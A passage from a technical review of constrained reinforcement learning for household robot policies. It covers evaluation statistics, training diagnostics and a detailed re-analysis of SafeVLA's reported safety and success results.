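SafeVLA's robots still did well on the tasks they trained on. Task reward helps preserve rewarded skills, because losing one lowers the return, but it doesn't protect skills that earn no reward in the current task. A robot trained only on searching could lose its ability to grasp without any drop in its search score. Testing it on the pick-up task would reveal the loss.

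### Evidence from language models

Most published tests of anchored, constrained training use language models. Generating a reply involves no physical environment, so the closed-form optimum applies directly. Huang and colleagues' method, constrained alignment via dualization (CAN), uses that formula to avoid alternating updates. They sampled 128 replies to each of 1,000 prompts from the reference model and scored each reply for helpfulness and safety. From these scores they estimated the dual function, found the best λ numerically, and fine-tuned the model once with λ fixed.

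They repeated this for eight safety targets. The predicted gains in safety matched the measured gains well, and the fine-tuned models nearly met their targets. Higher values of λ made the models safer but less helpful, as the theory predicts. Both training and this test used the same learned scoring models, so the match provides little evidence about errors in the scores. Separate comparisons judged by GPT-4 showed the same trade-off.

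CAN would require a lot of sampling for household robots. Sampling 128 attempts from each of 1,000 starting points, with up to 600 steps per attempt, could take 77 million steps, five times as many as SafeVLA's search run. CAN would also have trouble when safe behavior is rare. If the pretrained robot acted safely in 1% of attempts, about 28% of the starting points would have no safe attempts, so the estimate would contain no information about the reward for safe behavior at those points.

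To help choose a cost budget, developers could log a few thousand episodes from the pretrained robot, weight each one by $\exp((R-\lambda C)/\beta)$, where $R$ and $C$ are its total reward and cost, and raise λ until the weighted average cost meets the budget. If a handful of episodes get nearly all the weight, the budget requires behavior that the pretrained robot rarely shows. The estimate is optimistic because it treats lucky outcomes as if the robot could choose them.

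*Safe RLHF* tests the alternating updates by comparing its adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights on harmfulness, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the multiplier, according to GPT-4's judgments. All three rounds used the same KL coefficient, β = 0.1, so these results don't show how much the KL penalty contributed. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to models that take images as well as text, which is closer to a VLA's input, and reports improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. It also puts the KL term into both reward and cost before dividing by $1+\lambda$.

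*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the anchor but, like P3O, replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty on cost above the limit. In the two-route example, the penalty weight has to exceed the final λ, so a weight of 1 would be enough at β = 0.1 but far too low at β = 1. Developers who change the anchor therefore have to recheck the penalty weight.

Another option is to leave the pretrained weights unchanged. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does this with a language model, applying the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. A robot could do something similar by sampling several motions from its pretrained policy and choosing one with probability proportional to $\exp((r-\lambda c)/\beta)$. It would need a reliable prediction of each motion's long-run reward $r$ and cost $c$ before it moved.

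## Reading the training logs and checking the budget

A finished run produces training curves and a saved policy. The curves show whether training behaved as it should, but checking whether the policy meets the cost budget requires running it in new episodes.

### Curves to log

- Undiscounted cost per episode, plotted against the budget, together with the exact number that the multiplier update receives.
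- The multiplier λ, with its cap if it has one.
- Success rate and the distance the robot travels.
- The KL divergence from the reference policy, as well as the divergence between successive policies that PPO libraries usually log.
- The error of the reward and cost value networks.
- The cost of each hazard separately.

The mean squared error of the cost value network can be misleading when violations are rare. If the target is 1 in the 1% of recorded steps that precede a violation and 0 elsewhere, a network that always predicts 0 has an error of only 0.01. The explained variance is $1 - \operatorname{Var}(G - V_C)/\operatorname{Var}(G)$, where $G$ is the cost that actually followed and $V_C$ is the network's prediction. It is 0 for this network, which shows that the predictions account for none of the variation in cost.

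Success rate is safer to log than return when the reward includes a training bonus. In *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL*, two methods had logged returns of 21.6 and 63.9 in simulated racing. Without the image model's bonus, their returns differed by less than 0.1.

Once a run has settled, either the cost is level at the budget and λ is steady above zero, or the cost is below the budget and λ is zero. The table lists other patterns that may appear in the curves.

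| Symptom | Likely causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| λ climbs without end and cost stays above budget | The budget is out of reach, the anchor is too tight, or the cost detector flags harmless steps | Test the budget by training on cost alone, then fix whichever cause applies |
| λ sits at its cap and cost stays above budget | The cap is lower than the λ the budget requires | Raise the cap, and if cost still doesn't fall, treat the budget as out of reach |
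| λ stays at zero with cost above budget | The update receives a different number from the plotted one, such as discounted cost or violations per chunk, or has a sign error | Log the number the update receives and work through one update by hand |
| Cost and λ swing regularly | The multiplier update has too little damping | Add a proportional term or strengthen the anchor |
| Success collapses when λ jumps | A few costly episodes raised λ, which left reward with little weight | Average cost over more episodes, lower the gains, and resume from a checkpoint saved before the jump |
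| Cost is low and the robot hardly moves | The budget is very tight, or λ stayed high for too long | Compare distance travelled with the pretrained robot's, then loosen the budget or bring λ down faster |
| Total cost meets the budget while one hazard gets worse | All hazards share one limit | Give that hazard its own limit |

Developers can tell oscillation from noise by plotting the multiplier λ against cost instead of time. An oscillating run traces loops because λ lags cost by a quarter of a cycle, while a noisy run produces a scatter. If λ is capped, the analysis in *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) requires the cap to be above the optimal λ, which developers don't know in advance.

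### Low cost from a robot that stays put

A robot can have a low cost because it is careful or because it barely moves. In the racing experiments of *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL*, none of 1,000 test episodes completed the first of seven route stages. Across six methods, average cost correlated with distance travelled at 0.978, so the policies with lower cost were largely the ones that drove less. In the paper's hardest driving setting, adding the image-model bonus lowered the share of episodes with more than four times the permitted cost from 31.6% to 19.4%. But 28.6% of episodes with the bonus had no cost and very little return, compared with 5.2% without it, so part of the improvement may have come from inactivity.

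Success rate does not always show how much a robot did. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Binary Success* that a robot that completes 90% of a task and a robot that stays frozen both have a success rate of zero. Measuring partial progress distinguishes them. Cost per meter also helps, because it accounts for how far a robot moved. A robot with one violation in 10 meters has a lower total cost than one with two violations in 40 meters, but it breaks rules twice as often per meter.

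### Choosing a checkpoint

Training programs usually save many checkpoints. If you test them all and keep the one with the lowest measured cost, that measurement underestimates its true cost, because the choice favors lucky measurements.

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true average cost of 2.5, above the search budget of 2.32. Each one runs 200 test episodes, and cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 5, so each measured average has a standard error of $5/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.35$. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the ten measured averages will be about 1.96, and at least one will fall under the budget 97% of the time. Developers who report the lowest average would almost always claim that a policy meets the budget, even though all ten exceed it.

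Testing all the checkpoints in the same scenes makes the errors in their cost estimates more alike, which reduces the selection bias but doesn't remove it. The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of scenes and measure its cost once on another. The same applies to choosing among training seeds or multiplier gains.

Choosing the last checkpoint in advance also avoids the bias, but then the result depends on where in an oscillation the run stopped. The convergence guarantees for primal-dual training typically apply to a mixture policy, which picks one of the policies from the run at random before it acts. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) explains that this averaging is necessary because, in some cases, training never converges without it. The mixture can therefore meet the budget while the last policy exceeds it, as in the cup example.

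*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) reports a small experiment in which the last policy of a plain primal-dual method violated the constraint because of oscillation. Two methods designed to damp the oscillation had last policies that satisfied the constraint, though one of them earned slightly less reward.

Developers could deploy the mixture itself. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this means storing every policy, and that the constraint holds only on average over the random choice of policy, so any single policy may violate it badly. With 0.4 GB adapters, 100 saved policies would take only 40 GB, so for a household robot the risk of violations matters more than the storage.

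Their alternative produces a single policy by adding an entropy bonus, averaging λ over the run (in one version), and then training again from the initial policy with λ held at that average. The bonus works like a KL anchor whose reference policy acts at random, and it leaves only one best policy for each λ. The proofs cover small problems and simple policies, not VLAs. Still, developers whose run keeps swinging could average λ over the last full swing, hold it there with a KL anchor, train until cost settles, and test the result.

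### No violations in 200 episodes

A clean test still leaves room for violations. If a robot breaks a rule in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the chance of 200 clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^{200}$. This chance drops to 5% at

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.015$$

so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound for zero failures. *CORE-RL* (2026), a procedure for certifying trained policies, uses Clopper–Pearson intervals because the usual normal approximation is unreliable near 0 and 1. For a clean test, that approximation gives an interval of zero width.

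The 1.5% bound applies to the share of episodes in which the robot breaks a rule, whereas the budget applies to the average number of violating steps per episode. If an episode could contain 600 violating steps, a 1.5% rate would allow an average cost of about 8.9. The clean test therefore shows that the policy meets a budget of 2.32 only if no episode can cost more than about 155.

Testing for rare hazards takes many more episodes. To check the stove budget of 0.004 contacts per episode, developers would need about 750 episodes without a contact, assuming that each contact lasts one step. Tests on physical robots are far smaller, usually 10 to 60 trials according to Snyder and colleagues. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) calculates that ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of 72%.

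### A confidence bound for average cost

Suppose a policy averages a cost of 2.0 over 200 episodes, with a standard deviation of 5. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its true average is

$$2.0 + 1.645\times\frac{5}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 2.58$$

The bound is above the budget of 2.32, so the test does not show that the policy meets the budget, even though the measured average is within it. With this spread, 200 episodes would have to average 1.74 or less to pass. If the average and spread stayed the same, about 660 episodes would bring the bound down to 2.32. But measured averages vary, and a policy with a true average of 2.0 would need about 1,500 episodes to pass four times out of five. Developers can make the test easier to pass by training with a lower budget than the one they test against. A policy with a true average of about 1.4 would pass a 200-episode test four times out of five.

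This formula assumes that the measured average is roughly normally distributed. Episode costs often have a heavy tail, with many zeros and a few very large values, so the approximation can be poor. The bootstrap drops that assumption:

1. Draw 200 episodes at random from the 200 test episodes, with repeats allowed.
2. Compute their average cost.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the averages.
4. Take the 95th percentile as the upper bound.

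The bootstrap allows for skewed data, but it can't account for a kind of episode that never occurred in the test. Suppose one episode in 200 has a cost of 300 because the robot gets stuck against a cabinet, and all the others have a cost of 1. The true average is about 2.5. There is a 37% chance that the test contains no episode where the robot gets stuck, and then both the formula and the bootstrap give an upper bound of 1.

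Some bounds hold for any cost distribution and any number of trials, provided cost has a known maximum. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) lists Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities and newer methods based on betting. With a maximum of 600, Hoeffding's inequality adds about 52 to the measured average, so the bound is too loose to be useful here.

The betting method keeps a running score $E$ that starts at 1 and changes after each episode with cost $C_n$:

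$$E_n = E_{n-1}\Big(1 + \xi\,\frac{b - C_n}{C_{\max}}\Big)$$

Developers choose the bet size $\xi$, between 0 and 1, before each episode. If the policy's true cost is at or above the budget, the score cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Developers can therefore check the score after every episode and stop as soon as it reaches 20. If they instead checked an ordinary confidence interval after every episode and stopped at the first good result, they would get false passes much more than 5% of the time.

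Snyder and colleagues use the same idea to compare two policies, replacing $b - C_n$ with the difference between their scores, and report up to 70% fewer trials than tests of a fixed size. Testing a heavy-tailed cost against a budget is harder. With a maximum of 600 and a true cost of 2.0, the score would take about 6,000 episodes to reach 20. That may be practical in simulation, but on a physical robot, developers would have to lower the maximum, for example with a safety stop that ends the episode after a set number of violations and stays in place after deployment.

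Developers should also report how often an episode's cost far exceeds the limit. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* gives the share of episodes over the limit and the share over four times the limit. For plain Lagrangian PPO in the hardest driving setting, these were 39.2% and 31.6%, so most episodes over the limit had more than four times the allowed cost.

### Training seeds and test scenes

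These intervals describe one saved policy. They are enough for deciding whether to deploy it, but showing that a training method keeps robots within budget takes several training runs. In the driving experiments, two sets of runs with the same effective configuration differed by 7 to 8 percentage points in their rate of extreme episodes. On the four seeds they shared in the hardest setting, they differed by 11.5 points, nearly as large as the 12.2-point improvement from the bonus in that setting.

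For a claim about the method, the bootstrap should resample whole training runs instead of episodes. With three runs for each of two methods, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups of three, so an exact permutation test can never give a one-sided p-value below 0.05.

Test episodes can also depend on one another. Suppose the 200 episodes come from 20 houses with ten episodes each, and costs within a house have a correlation of 0.2. The test then gives about as much information as 71 independent episodes, and the upper bound in the example rises from 2.58 to 2.97. The problem is worse when nobody resets the scene, because a chair that the robot knocks over in one job may block it in the next. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial tasks without resets, recommends treating each full run as one observation or modelling the dependence between jobs. It warns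 that standard corrections for dependence can be unreliable with few runs.

The test scenes should be new to the robot, and this needs checking. The driving benchmark had 10,000 training scenes and numbered its evaluation scenes from 10,000 upward, but the software divided each number by 10,000 and used the remainder, so scene 10,000 was training scene 0. A result also applies only to the conditions tested. When Tayal and Nambi changed the colors in the simulated homes, the SafeVLA policy's cost on the search task rose from 1.82 to 3.42, above the budget of 2.32.

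Physical tests have the same problem. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, but failed all eight attempts from the same starting positions after somebody reorganized the laboratory. They recommend alternating between the policies being compared in one session, without telling the evaluator which is running.

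People can also score episodes incorrectly. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), separate reviewers rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical trials and corrected five. Rechecking is especially useful for rare hazards, where one missed contact can change the conclusion.

### Reporting checklist

Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise developers to define success before testing and to report trial counts, starting conditions and failures as well as percentages. For a policy trained under a cost budget, a full report should:

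1. State the budget, how the developers chose it, and whether it covers discounted or undiscounted cost, per step or per chunk.
2. Define a violation and a success. Tayal and Nambi count an episode as a success only if it contains no violations, so their success rates are not comparable with rates that ignore cost.
3. Give the multiplier's starting value, learning rate or gains, cap and optimizer.
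4. Show the training curves for every seed, including λ and the total cost over budget during training.
5. Say which checkpoint the developers tested, how they chose it, and which scenes they used for the choice.
6. Give the number of training seeds, test scenes and episodes per scene, and confirm that the scenes were not in the training pool.
7. Give the episode step limit and say whether the policy sampled its actions or always took the most likely one.
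8. Report average cost with a one-sided upper bound, the method behind the bound, and the share of episodes far over budget.
9. Report the cost of each hazard, with an upper bound on the rate of any hazard that never occurred.
10. Report success rate and distance travelled beside cost, for the pretrained policy as well as the fine-tuned one.
11. Describe the worst episodes individually and release the recordings.

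## What SafeVLA did and what its numbers show

Zhang and colleagues posted SafeVLA in March 2025, revised it that May and presented it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later that year. They describe it as the first systematic attempt to build safety limits into a VLA with constrained reinforcement learning. The abstract reports 83.58% less cost and 3.85% more success than FLaRe, the baseline trained on task reward alone. The published tables contain enough detail to recompute both numbers and to see which parts of the result are solid.

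### Houses, tasks and hazard rules

SafeVLA trained and tested its robot in AI2-THOR, a simulator of realistic indoor scenes. A generator called ProcTHOR produced the 150,000 houses, and the objects in them came from a library of 800,000 3D models. Zhang and colleagues split the houses ten to one between training and testing, so the robot was tested in houses it had not been trained in. Of the more than 13,000 test houses, the evaluation used 200 for the search task, 171 for pick-up and 172 for fetch, with one attempt in each house.

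In the search task, the robot must find a named object in the house. In the pick-up task, it starts in front of a surface and must lift a named object. The fetch task combines the two. An attempt that runs past 600 steps counts as a failure. Training took 15 million steps each for search and pick-up, and 25 million for fetch.

The robot uses two color cameras mounted at right angles, one facing the direction of travel and the other facing the arm. At each step it picks one of 20 actions. It can move 20 cm forward or back, turn by 6 or 30 degrees, shift the arm by 2 or 10 cm along two axes, rotate the gripper, pick up, put down, signal that part of the task is finished, or end the attempt.

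Simple programs decide whether a step breaks a rule. For corners, the program looks at points on a map of the house within a fixed radius of the robot. It counts the points the robot can reach, $N$, and those it can't, $M$, and records a violation if

$$\frac{N}{M} \le \text{threshold} \quad\text{and the robot collided at that step}$$

For dangerous equipment, it records a violation when the robot touches a listed object whose state has changed, for example because it moved. The list includes much more than stoves. In the recordings Zhang and colleagues published, pushing a cooler across the floor and dragging a pitchfork both count as violations. The rules for blind spots, fragile items and precariously placed objects apply to a sequence of steps instead of a single step.

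The March version of the paper recorded two costs instead of the May version's five hazards. The object cost was 1 when an object moved or turned by more than a set amount, and the robot cost was 1 when the robot hit something that could damage it. The sum of these two costs matches the May version's total to the third decimal for every method and task. The five hazards are therefore probably a new way of sorting the same recorded violations, and the policies are probably the same.

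Under either set of rules, cost is a count of steps and does not measure force. A robot wedged against a cabinet for 100 steps can accumulate a cost of 100, while one that breaks a vase in a single movement may add only 1.

### A small model

SafeVLA starts from SPOC, which learned by imitating millions of frames of expert behavior in generated houses. In SPOC, three transformer layers combine the outputs of a pretrained image encoder and a pretrained text encoder, and three more process the last 100 steps and output an action. All six layers have a width of 512.

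These settings allow a rough count of the parameters. The attention part of a layer has four matrices of 512 by 512, and the feed-forward part has two of 512 by 2,048 if it is four times as wide as the rest, which is common but which the settings table doesn't specify:

$$6 \times \big(4\times 512^2 + 2\times 512\times 2048\big) \approx 19 \text{ million}$$

The image and text encoders add more parameters. OpenVLA has seven billion parameters, about 370 times as many as these six layers. Even if SPOC's encoders were several times larger than the rest of the model, SPOC would still be dozens of times smaller than OpenVLA.

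SafeVLA is therefore good evidence that Lagrangian PPO can fine-tune a pretrained policy that uses camera images and follows written instructions. It provides little evidence about models with billions of parameters, because it did not involve most of the difficulties that arise with them, such as those from adapters, action chunks and flow matching.

### The main results

The table gives success rate and average cumulative cost. In the rows marked "boxes", the simulator showed the model where the target object was in each image, which gave it information the other methods did not have.

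| Method | Search | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 0.865 / 1.854 | 0.928 / 0.372 | 0.637 / 8.084 |
| FLaRe (reward only) | 0.822 / 12.356 | 0.912 / 7.076 | 0.605 / 43.364 |
| FLaRe-RS (fixed penalty) | 0.750 / 4.755 | 0.918 / 7.496 | 0.450 / 18.190 |
| SPOC, DINOv2 images | 0.430 / 13.504 | 0.860 / 10.288 | 0.140 / 13.970 |
| SPOC, SigLIP images | 0.584 / 14.618 | 0.883 / 6.111 | 0.140 / 32.413 |
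| SPOC, SigLIP images, more data | 0.380 / 17.594 | 0.830 / 5.713 | 0.135 / 41.391 |
| SPOC, SigLIP images, boxes | 0.815 / 23.544 | 0.900 / 13.912 | 0.597 / 40.114 |
| SPOC, SigLIP images, more data, boxes | 0.849 / 17.497 | 0.918 / 3.888 | 0.561 / 26.607 |
| Poliformer (no pretraining) | 0.804 / 9.218 | not applicable | not applicable |

The fairest comparisons are with the two FLaRe rows, because both policies started from the same pretrained model as SafeVLA and trained for at least as many steps. In every column, SafeVLA has a lower cost and a higher success rate than every other model, including those with boxes.

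The boxes show the robot where the target is but don't help it avoid furniture on the way. They raised the search success of the model with more data from 38% to 84.9%, while its cost barely changed, from 17.6 to 17.5. The other SigLIP model's cost rose by more than half.

The finding that reward-only training tripled the cost of fetching holds only against the DINOv2 version of SPOC, which had a cost of 14. The other two versions fetched just as rarely and had costs of 32 and 41, close to FLaRe's 43. So how much reinforcement learning seems to raise the cost depends on which imitation model it is compared with.

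### Recomputing the headline numbers

The 83.58% is the fall in cost after adding up the three tasks:

$$1 - \frac{1.854 + 0.372 + 8.084}{12.356 + 7.076 + 43.364} = 1 - \frac{10.310}{62.796} \approx 0.8358$$

The fetch task dominates the published 83.58% reduction because it accounts for 69% of FLaRe's summed cost. The reductions by task are 85.0% on search, 94.7% on pick-up and 81.4% on fetch, with an unweighted average of 87.0%. Either way of averaging is defensible, and the published one gives the smaller reduction. In early versions, Zhang and colleagues called the result an 83.58% safety improvement. In the NeurIPS abstract, they call it a reduction in the cumulative cost of safety violations, which is more exact.

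The 3.85% is a relative increase. Average success was 0.81 for SafeVLA and 0.78 for FLaRe, a gain of 3.0 percentage points, and $0.81/0.78 \approx 1.0385$. The next table adds the standard error of each difference, treating the two sets of attempts as independent.

| Task | SafeVLA | FLaRe | Difference in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 86.5% | 82.2% | +4.3 | 3.6 |
| Pick up | 92.8% | 91.2% | +1.6 | 2.9 |
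| Fetch | 63.7% | 60.5% | +3.2 | 5.2 |
| Average | 81.0% | 78.0% | +3.0 | 2.3 |

None of the differences in success rate is as large as 1.5 standard errors. A 95% interval for the average difference runs from about 1.5 points worse to 7.6 points better. The data are compatible with no gain, but they make a large loss of success unlikely, which is the more important finding for a method that adds a safety limit. Zhang and colleagues say that SafeVLA maintains task performance, and the results support this.

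The interval covers chance in the test attempts only, and not the differences between training runs.

The number of attempts is also slightly uncertain. A success rate of 82.2% over 200 houses would mean 164.4 successes, so the evaluation probably left out a few attempts. Two correlation tests, described below, are consistent with a sample of about 189. Leaving out eleven attempts would barely change the success rates, but it could matter for cost, where a single attempt can have a large effect.

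### Two values for the cost of fetching

SafeVLA reports a fetch cost of 8.084 in its main table and 8.984 in a later one. The March version shows that the difference comes from object cost, which is 0.154 in one table and 1.054 in the other, while robot cost is 7.93 in both. The discrepancy looks like a copying mistake, and the larger number is more likely to be correct. In four tests that changed the colors, lighting or materials in the houses, object cost on fetch was between 0.84 and 1.17. An object cost of 0.15 in the unchanged houses would be odd when it was about 1 in all four of those tests.

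If 8.984 is right, the fetch policy finished about 4% over its inferred budget of 8.67, and the headline reduction becomes 82.1%. This would change the comparison with FLaRe little, but it would count against the claim that training met its constraint on every task.

Pick-up has a similar problem. The main table gives a success rate of 0.928 and a cost of 0.372, but the table of changed houses gives 0.915 and 1.196 for the unchanged houses. The second cost is more than three times the first, though both are under the inferred budget of about 1.4.

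### Which harms went away

Most of FLaRe's cost came from corner and blind-spot collisions, which is consistent with the older two-way split. On the search task, 12.021 of FLaRe's 12.356 units were robot cost, which comes from the robot hitting something that could damage it.

The recordings show examples of such costs. In one, the baseline robot gets trapped in a narrow hallway near an entrance and keeps hitting the furniture without getting free. In another, it catches on the corner of a table and shakes fragile items out of place. A robot that learns to avoid these situations lowers its cost and has more steps left to finish its task.

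This probably explains much of why safety improved here with so little loss in task performance. In the cup example, the safe route was worse for the task, so every reduction in harm also reduced task performance. In these houses, the most common harm was getting stuck, which is bad for the task as well. Developers should not expect the same result where being careful means being slow, as it does for a robot carrying hot liquid past a child.

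Damage to other objects was a much smaller part of the cost. On pick-up, object cost fell 92%, from 1.55 to 0.126. On search, it fell 53%, from 0.335 to 0.156. On fetch, it fell 92% or 46%, depending on which of the two object costs is right.

The cost of dangerous equipment was 0.065 per attempt for SafeVLA, up from 0.020 for FLaRe, although the text of the paper reports reductions in every category. Over 200 search attempts, these averages correspond to 13 and 4 violating steps. If every step were an independent event and both policies were equally likely to cause it, a split at least this uneven would happen about 5% of the time. But the steps aren't independent, because a robot that pushes a cooler for ten steps adds ten to the count. So the data don't establish that SafeVLA made contact with dangerous equipment more common, and they don't show a reduction either.

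A single shared limit allows such an increase, because 0.065 is too small a part of the 2.32 budget to move the multiplier much.

### Rare, very costly attempts

An average can hide a few terrible attempts, so Zhang and colleagues also plotted the distribution of cost. The worst FLaRe attempt had a cost of 358 and the worst SafeVLA attempt a cost of 10, and they base their claim of a 35-fold reduction in worst-case severity on this difference. FLaRe's worst successful attempt had a cost of 326, yet it counts as a full success in the main table. One published recording shows how this can happen. Told to find and hold a bowl, the baseline robot shoves a cooler, scatters billiard balls across the floor and repeatedly rams a drawer with its arm before picking up the bowl.

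The plots probably describe the search task, because the accompanying correlation tests imply about 189 attempts and neither of the other tasks had that many. If so, FLaRe's two worst attempts account for more than a quarter of its average cost on search. Without them, FLaRe's average falls to about 9.0 and SafeVLA's advantage falls from 85% to 79%, so the result doesn't depend on them.

A maximum of 10 also makes it possible to check the search budget without the raw data. If costs lie between 0 and 10 and average 1.854, their standard deviation cannot exceed

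$$\sqrt{1.854\times(10-1.854)} \approx 3.9$$

With a standard deviation of at most 3.9 over 189 attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the average is at most $1.854 + 1.645\times 3.9/\sqrt{189} \approx 2.32$, about equal to the budget. The true standard deviation is almost certainly smaller, which would lower the bound. The evidence is good that this policy meets its budget on search in unchanged houses.

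The claim that training eliminated attempts with a cost above 10 needs more caution. None of the 189 attempts exceeded 10, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.6% at 95% confidence. The claim also can't extend to fetch in general. Fetch cost averaged 8 to 9 in unchanged houses, so if no attempt exceeded 10, at least four in five would have to involve violations. With changed colors the average was 15.3, so some attempts must have exceeded 10.

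### Is safety independent of success?

Zhang and colleagues claim that SafeVLA decouples safety from task success, so that the robot behaves safely even when it fails. They tested this by measuring the correlation between an attempt's cost and whether it succeeded. For FLaRe the correlation was −0.39 ($p \approx 2\times10^{-8}$), meaning that failed attempts tended to have higher costs. For SafeVLA it was −0.18 ($p = 0.0136$), and because they used a 1% significance threshold, they accepted the hypothesis of no correlation.

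At the more usual 5% threshold, the same p-value rejects independence. Even a p-value above the threshold wouldn't show independence, since a small sample can miss a real correlation. The 95% interval for SafeVLA's correlation runs from about −0.04 to −0.31, which excludes zero. The difference between the two correlations has a p-value of roughly 0.02, so it wouldn't be significant at the 1% level either.

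The tests support a weaker claim, that safety cost depends less on success in SafeVLA than in FLaRe. Some dependence is natural, because a robot that fails by running out of steps has had more time to hit things. The low cost of the failures is what matters to the robot's owner. No attempt in the plots, successful or not, had a cost above 10.

### The fixed penalty

FLaRe-RS tests a simpler alternative to a multiplier by subtracting the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1, then training as FLaRe does. Compared with FLaRe, it lowered cost by 62% on search and 58% on fetch, but success fell by 7 and 15.5 percentage points. On pick-up, cost rose slightly. Its costs were about twice the budgets that SafeVLA trained against on search and fetch, and five times the budget on pick-up.

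A badly chosen penalty weight, the problem in the cup example, can't fully explain FLaRe-RS's weaker results, though another weight might have helped. SafeVLA had a higher success rate and a lower cost than FLaRe-RS on all three tasks. If success rate is a fair stand-in for reward, SafeVLA's policy scores higher on reward minus $w$ times cost for every weight $w \ge 0$, including the weight of 1 that FLaRe-RS trained on. The fixed-penalty run therefore failed to find a policy that scores higher on its own training objective.

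Several things could have limited FLaRe-RS. It mixes the penalty into the reward, so one value network has to predict both, and a few attempts with hundreds of collisions can obscure the task reward. SafeVLA predicts reward and cost separately. FLaRe-RS also applies the full penalty from the first update, when the pretrained robot still collides constantly and rarely succeeds, whereas SafeVLA's multiplier starts near zero. Or FLaRe-RS may have had a bad run.

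The comparison shows that the whole SafeVLA recipe beats this version of a fixed penalty, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting λ during training. That would require fixed-weight runs with the same separate value networks and merged update, with λ frozen at several values. *Safe RLHF* made a comparison closer to this for language models.

### Changed houses

Zhang and colleagues tested the robot outside its training conditions by changing the colors, lighting and surface materials of the test houses, one at a time and then all together. The table shows the sum of the object and robot costs from the March version.

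| Change | Search | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.865 / 1.85 | 0.915 / 1.20 | 0.637 / 8.98 |
| Color | 0.804 / 3.10 | 0.902 / 1.82 | 0.602 / 15.34 |
| Lighting | 0.833 / 2.49 | 0.928 / 0.69 | 0.605 / 8.52 |
| Materials | 0.839 / 2.98 | 0.916 / 0.64 | 0.653 / 8.24 |
| All three | 0.817 / 3.21 | 0.903 / 0.41 | 0.589 / 12.50 |
| Cost budget | 2.32 | about 1.4 | about 8.7 |

Success fell only slightly, by an average of 4.2 points on search, 0.3 on pick-up and 2.5 on fetch. Every cost was far below what FLaRe incurred in unchanged houses. The project page describes the impact as minimal.

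Cost exceeded the budget in seven of the twelve altered settings, including all four on search, where it rose by 59% on average. Of the three changes made individually, color raised cost the most on every task. Meeting a budget in one set of houses therefore doesn't guarantee meeting it in houses that look different, even when the layout, furniture and task stay the same.

Some of the variation must be noise. On pick-up and fetch, changing everything at once produced a lower cost than changing only the colors, which is hard to explain as an effect of the changes. With around 170 attempts per setting and occasional high-cost ones, chance alone could probably produce differences of one unit on pick-up and several on fetch.

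### Tasks the robot cannot finish

Zhang and colleagues also tested attempts that were certain or nearly certain to fail. FLaRe's average cost on these was 71.68, more than 32 times SafeVLA's 2.20 and nearly six times FLaRe's own average on the search task. If FLaRe's attempts ran for the full 600 steps, the robot broke a rule on about one step in eight. The recordings show the robot continuing to push against a door frame or a wall it can't get past.

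The most striking result in the paper is that SafeVLA's cost of 2.20 is hardly above its cost in normal searches. This matters for household use, because people will ask robots for objects that aren't there.

The robot could get such a low number by continuing to look while avoiding obstacles, or by giving up early, since ending the attempt is one of its 20 actions. Either is fine when the task is impossible, but giving up early would be a flaw if the robot also did it on tasks that were merely hard. SafeVLA's success rates suggest that it doesn't do this often, but the number of steps taken and the distance travelled in the failed attempts would show whether it does. The captions on the project page don't help much, because they describe SafeVLA's tendency ("more likely" to slow down, try other paths or stop) more than what happened in the clip.

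### The physical robot and the stated limits

The March version reported no tests on a physical robot. Zhang and colleagues called this its main limitation and attributed it to a lack of facilities and equipment. They argued that moving from simulation to a physical robot was feasible because SPOC, the base model, had succeeded in 56% of its real-world attempts, but that figure measures task success before any safety training.

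The later version adds a trial on a physical robot. The trial relied on estimates of each object's position and orientation, which the simulated robot doesn't need because it works from camera images. The paper reports no success rate or violation rate for the trial. The trial therefore shows that the approach can run on hardware, but not whether a policy trained to a budget of 2.32 in simulation stays near that budget in a real home. The closest substitute is the changed-house tests, where a change of color alone raised search cost to a third over the budget.

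Zhang and colleagues also note that the safety rules apply the same way throughout every task and can't depend on the instruction. The robot therefore could not follow a request such as "be careful with the blue vase." They leave changing surroundings and interaction with people to future work. The way the program assigns blame is also provisional. It blames a multi-step hazard on the last step, so the cost value network has to work out which earlier step caused it.

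*SafeVLA* also says that reliable behavior in the real world will require protection from outside the policy, such as physical barriers or a filter on the robot's actions. *VLSA* (2025), which proposes a safety layer that needs no training, goes further, objecting that this kind of reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective and has no explicit mechanism to enforce limits while the robot is running. *VLSA* calls the objective a reward penalty, which describes FLaRe-RS better than it describes a constraint with an adaptive multiplier. But *VLSA* is right about the lack of enforcement at run time. The multiplier exists only during training, and the deployed SafeVLA policy has no budget, no count of its violations and nothing that checks an action before the robot carries it out.

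## Studies that re-ran or extended the method

Zhang and colleagues trained a small model in one simulator, with budgets they set themselves. Two teams have since run their method on much larger models, but both were testing a replacement for it, so they had little reason to tune it carefully.

### SafeVLA's recipe on five tasks

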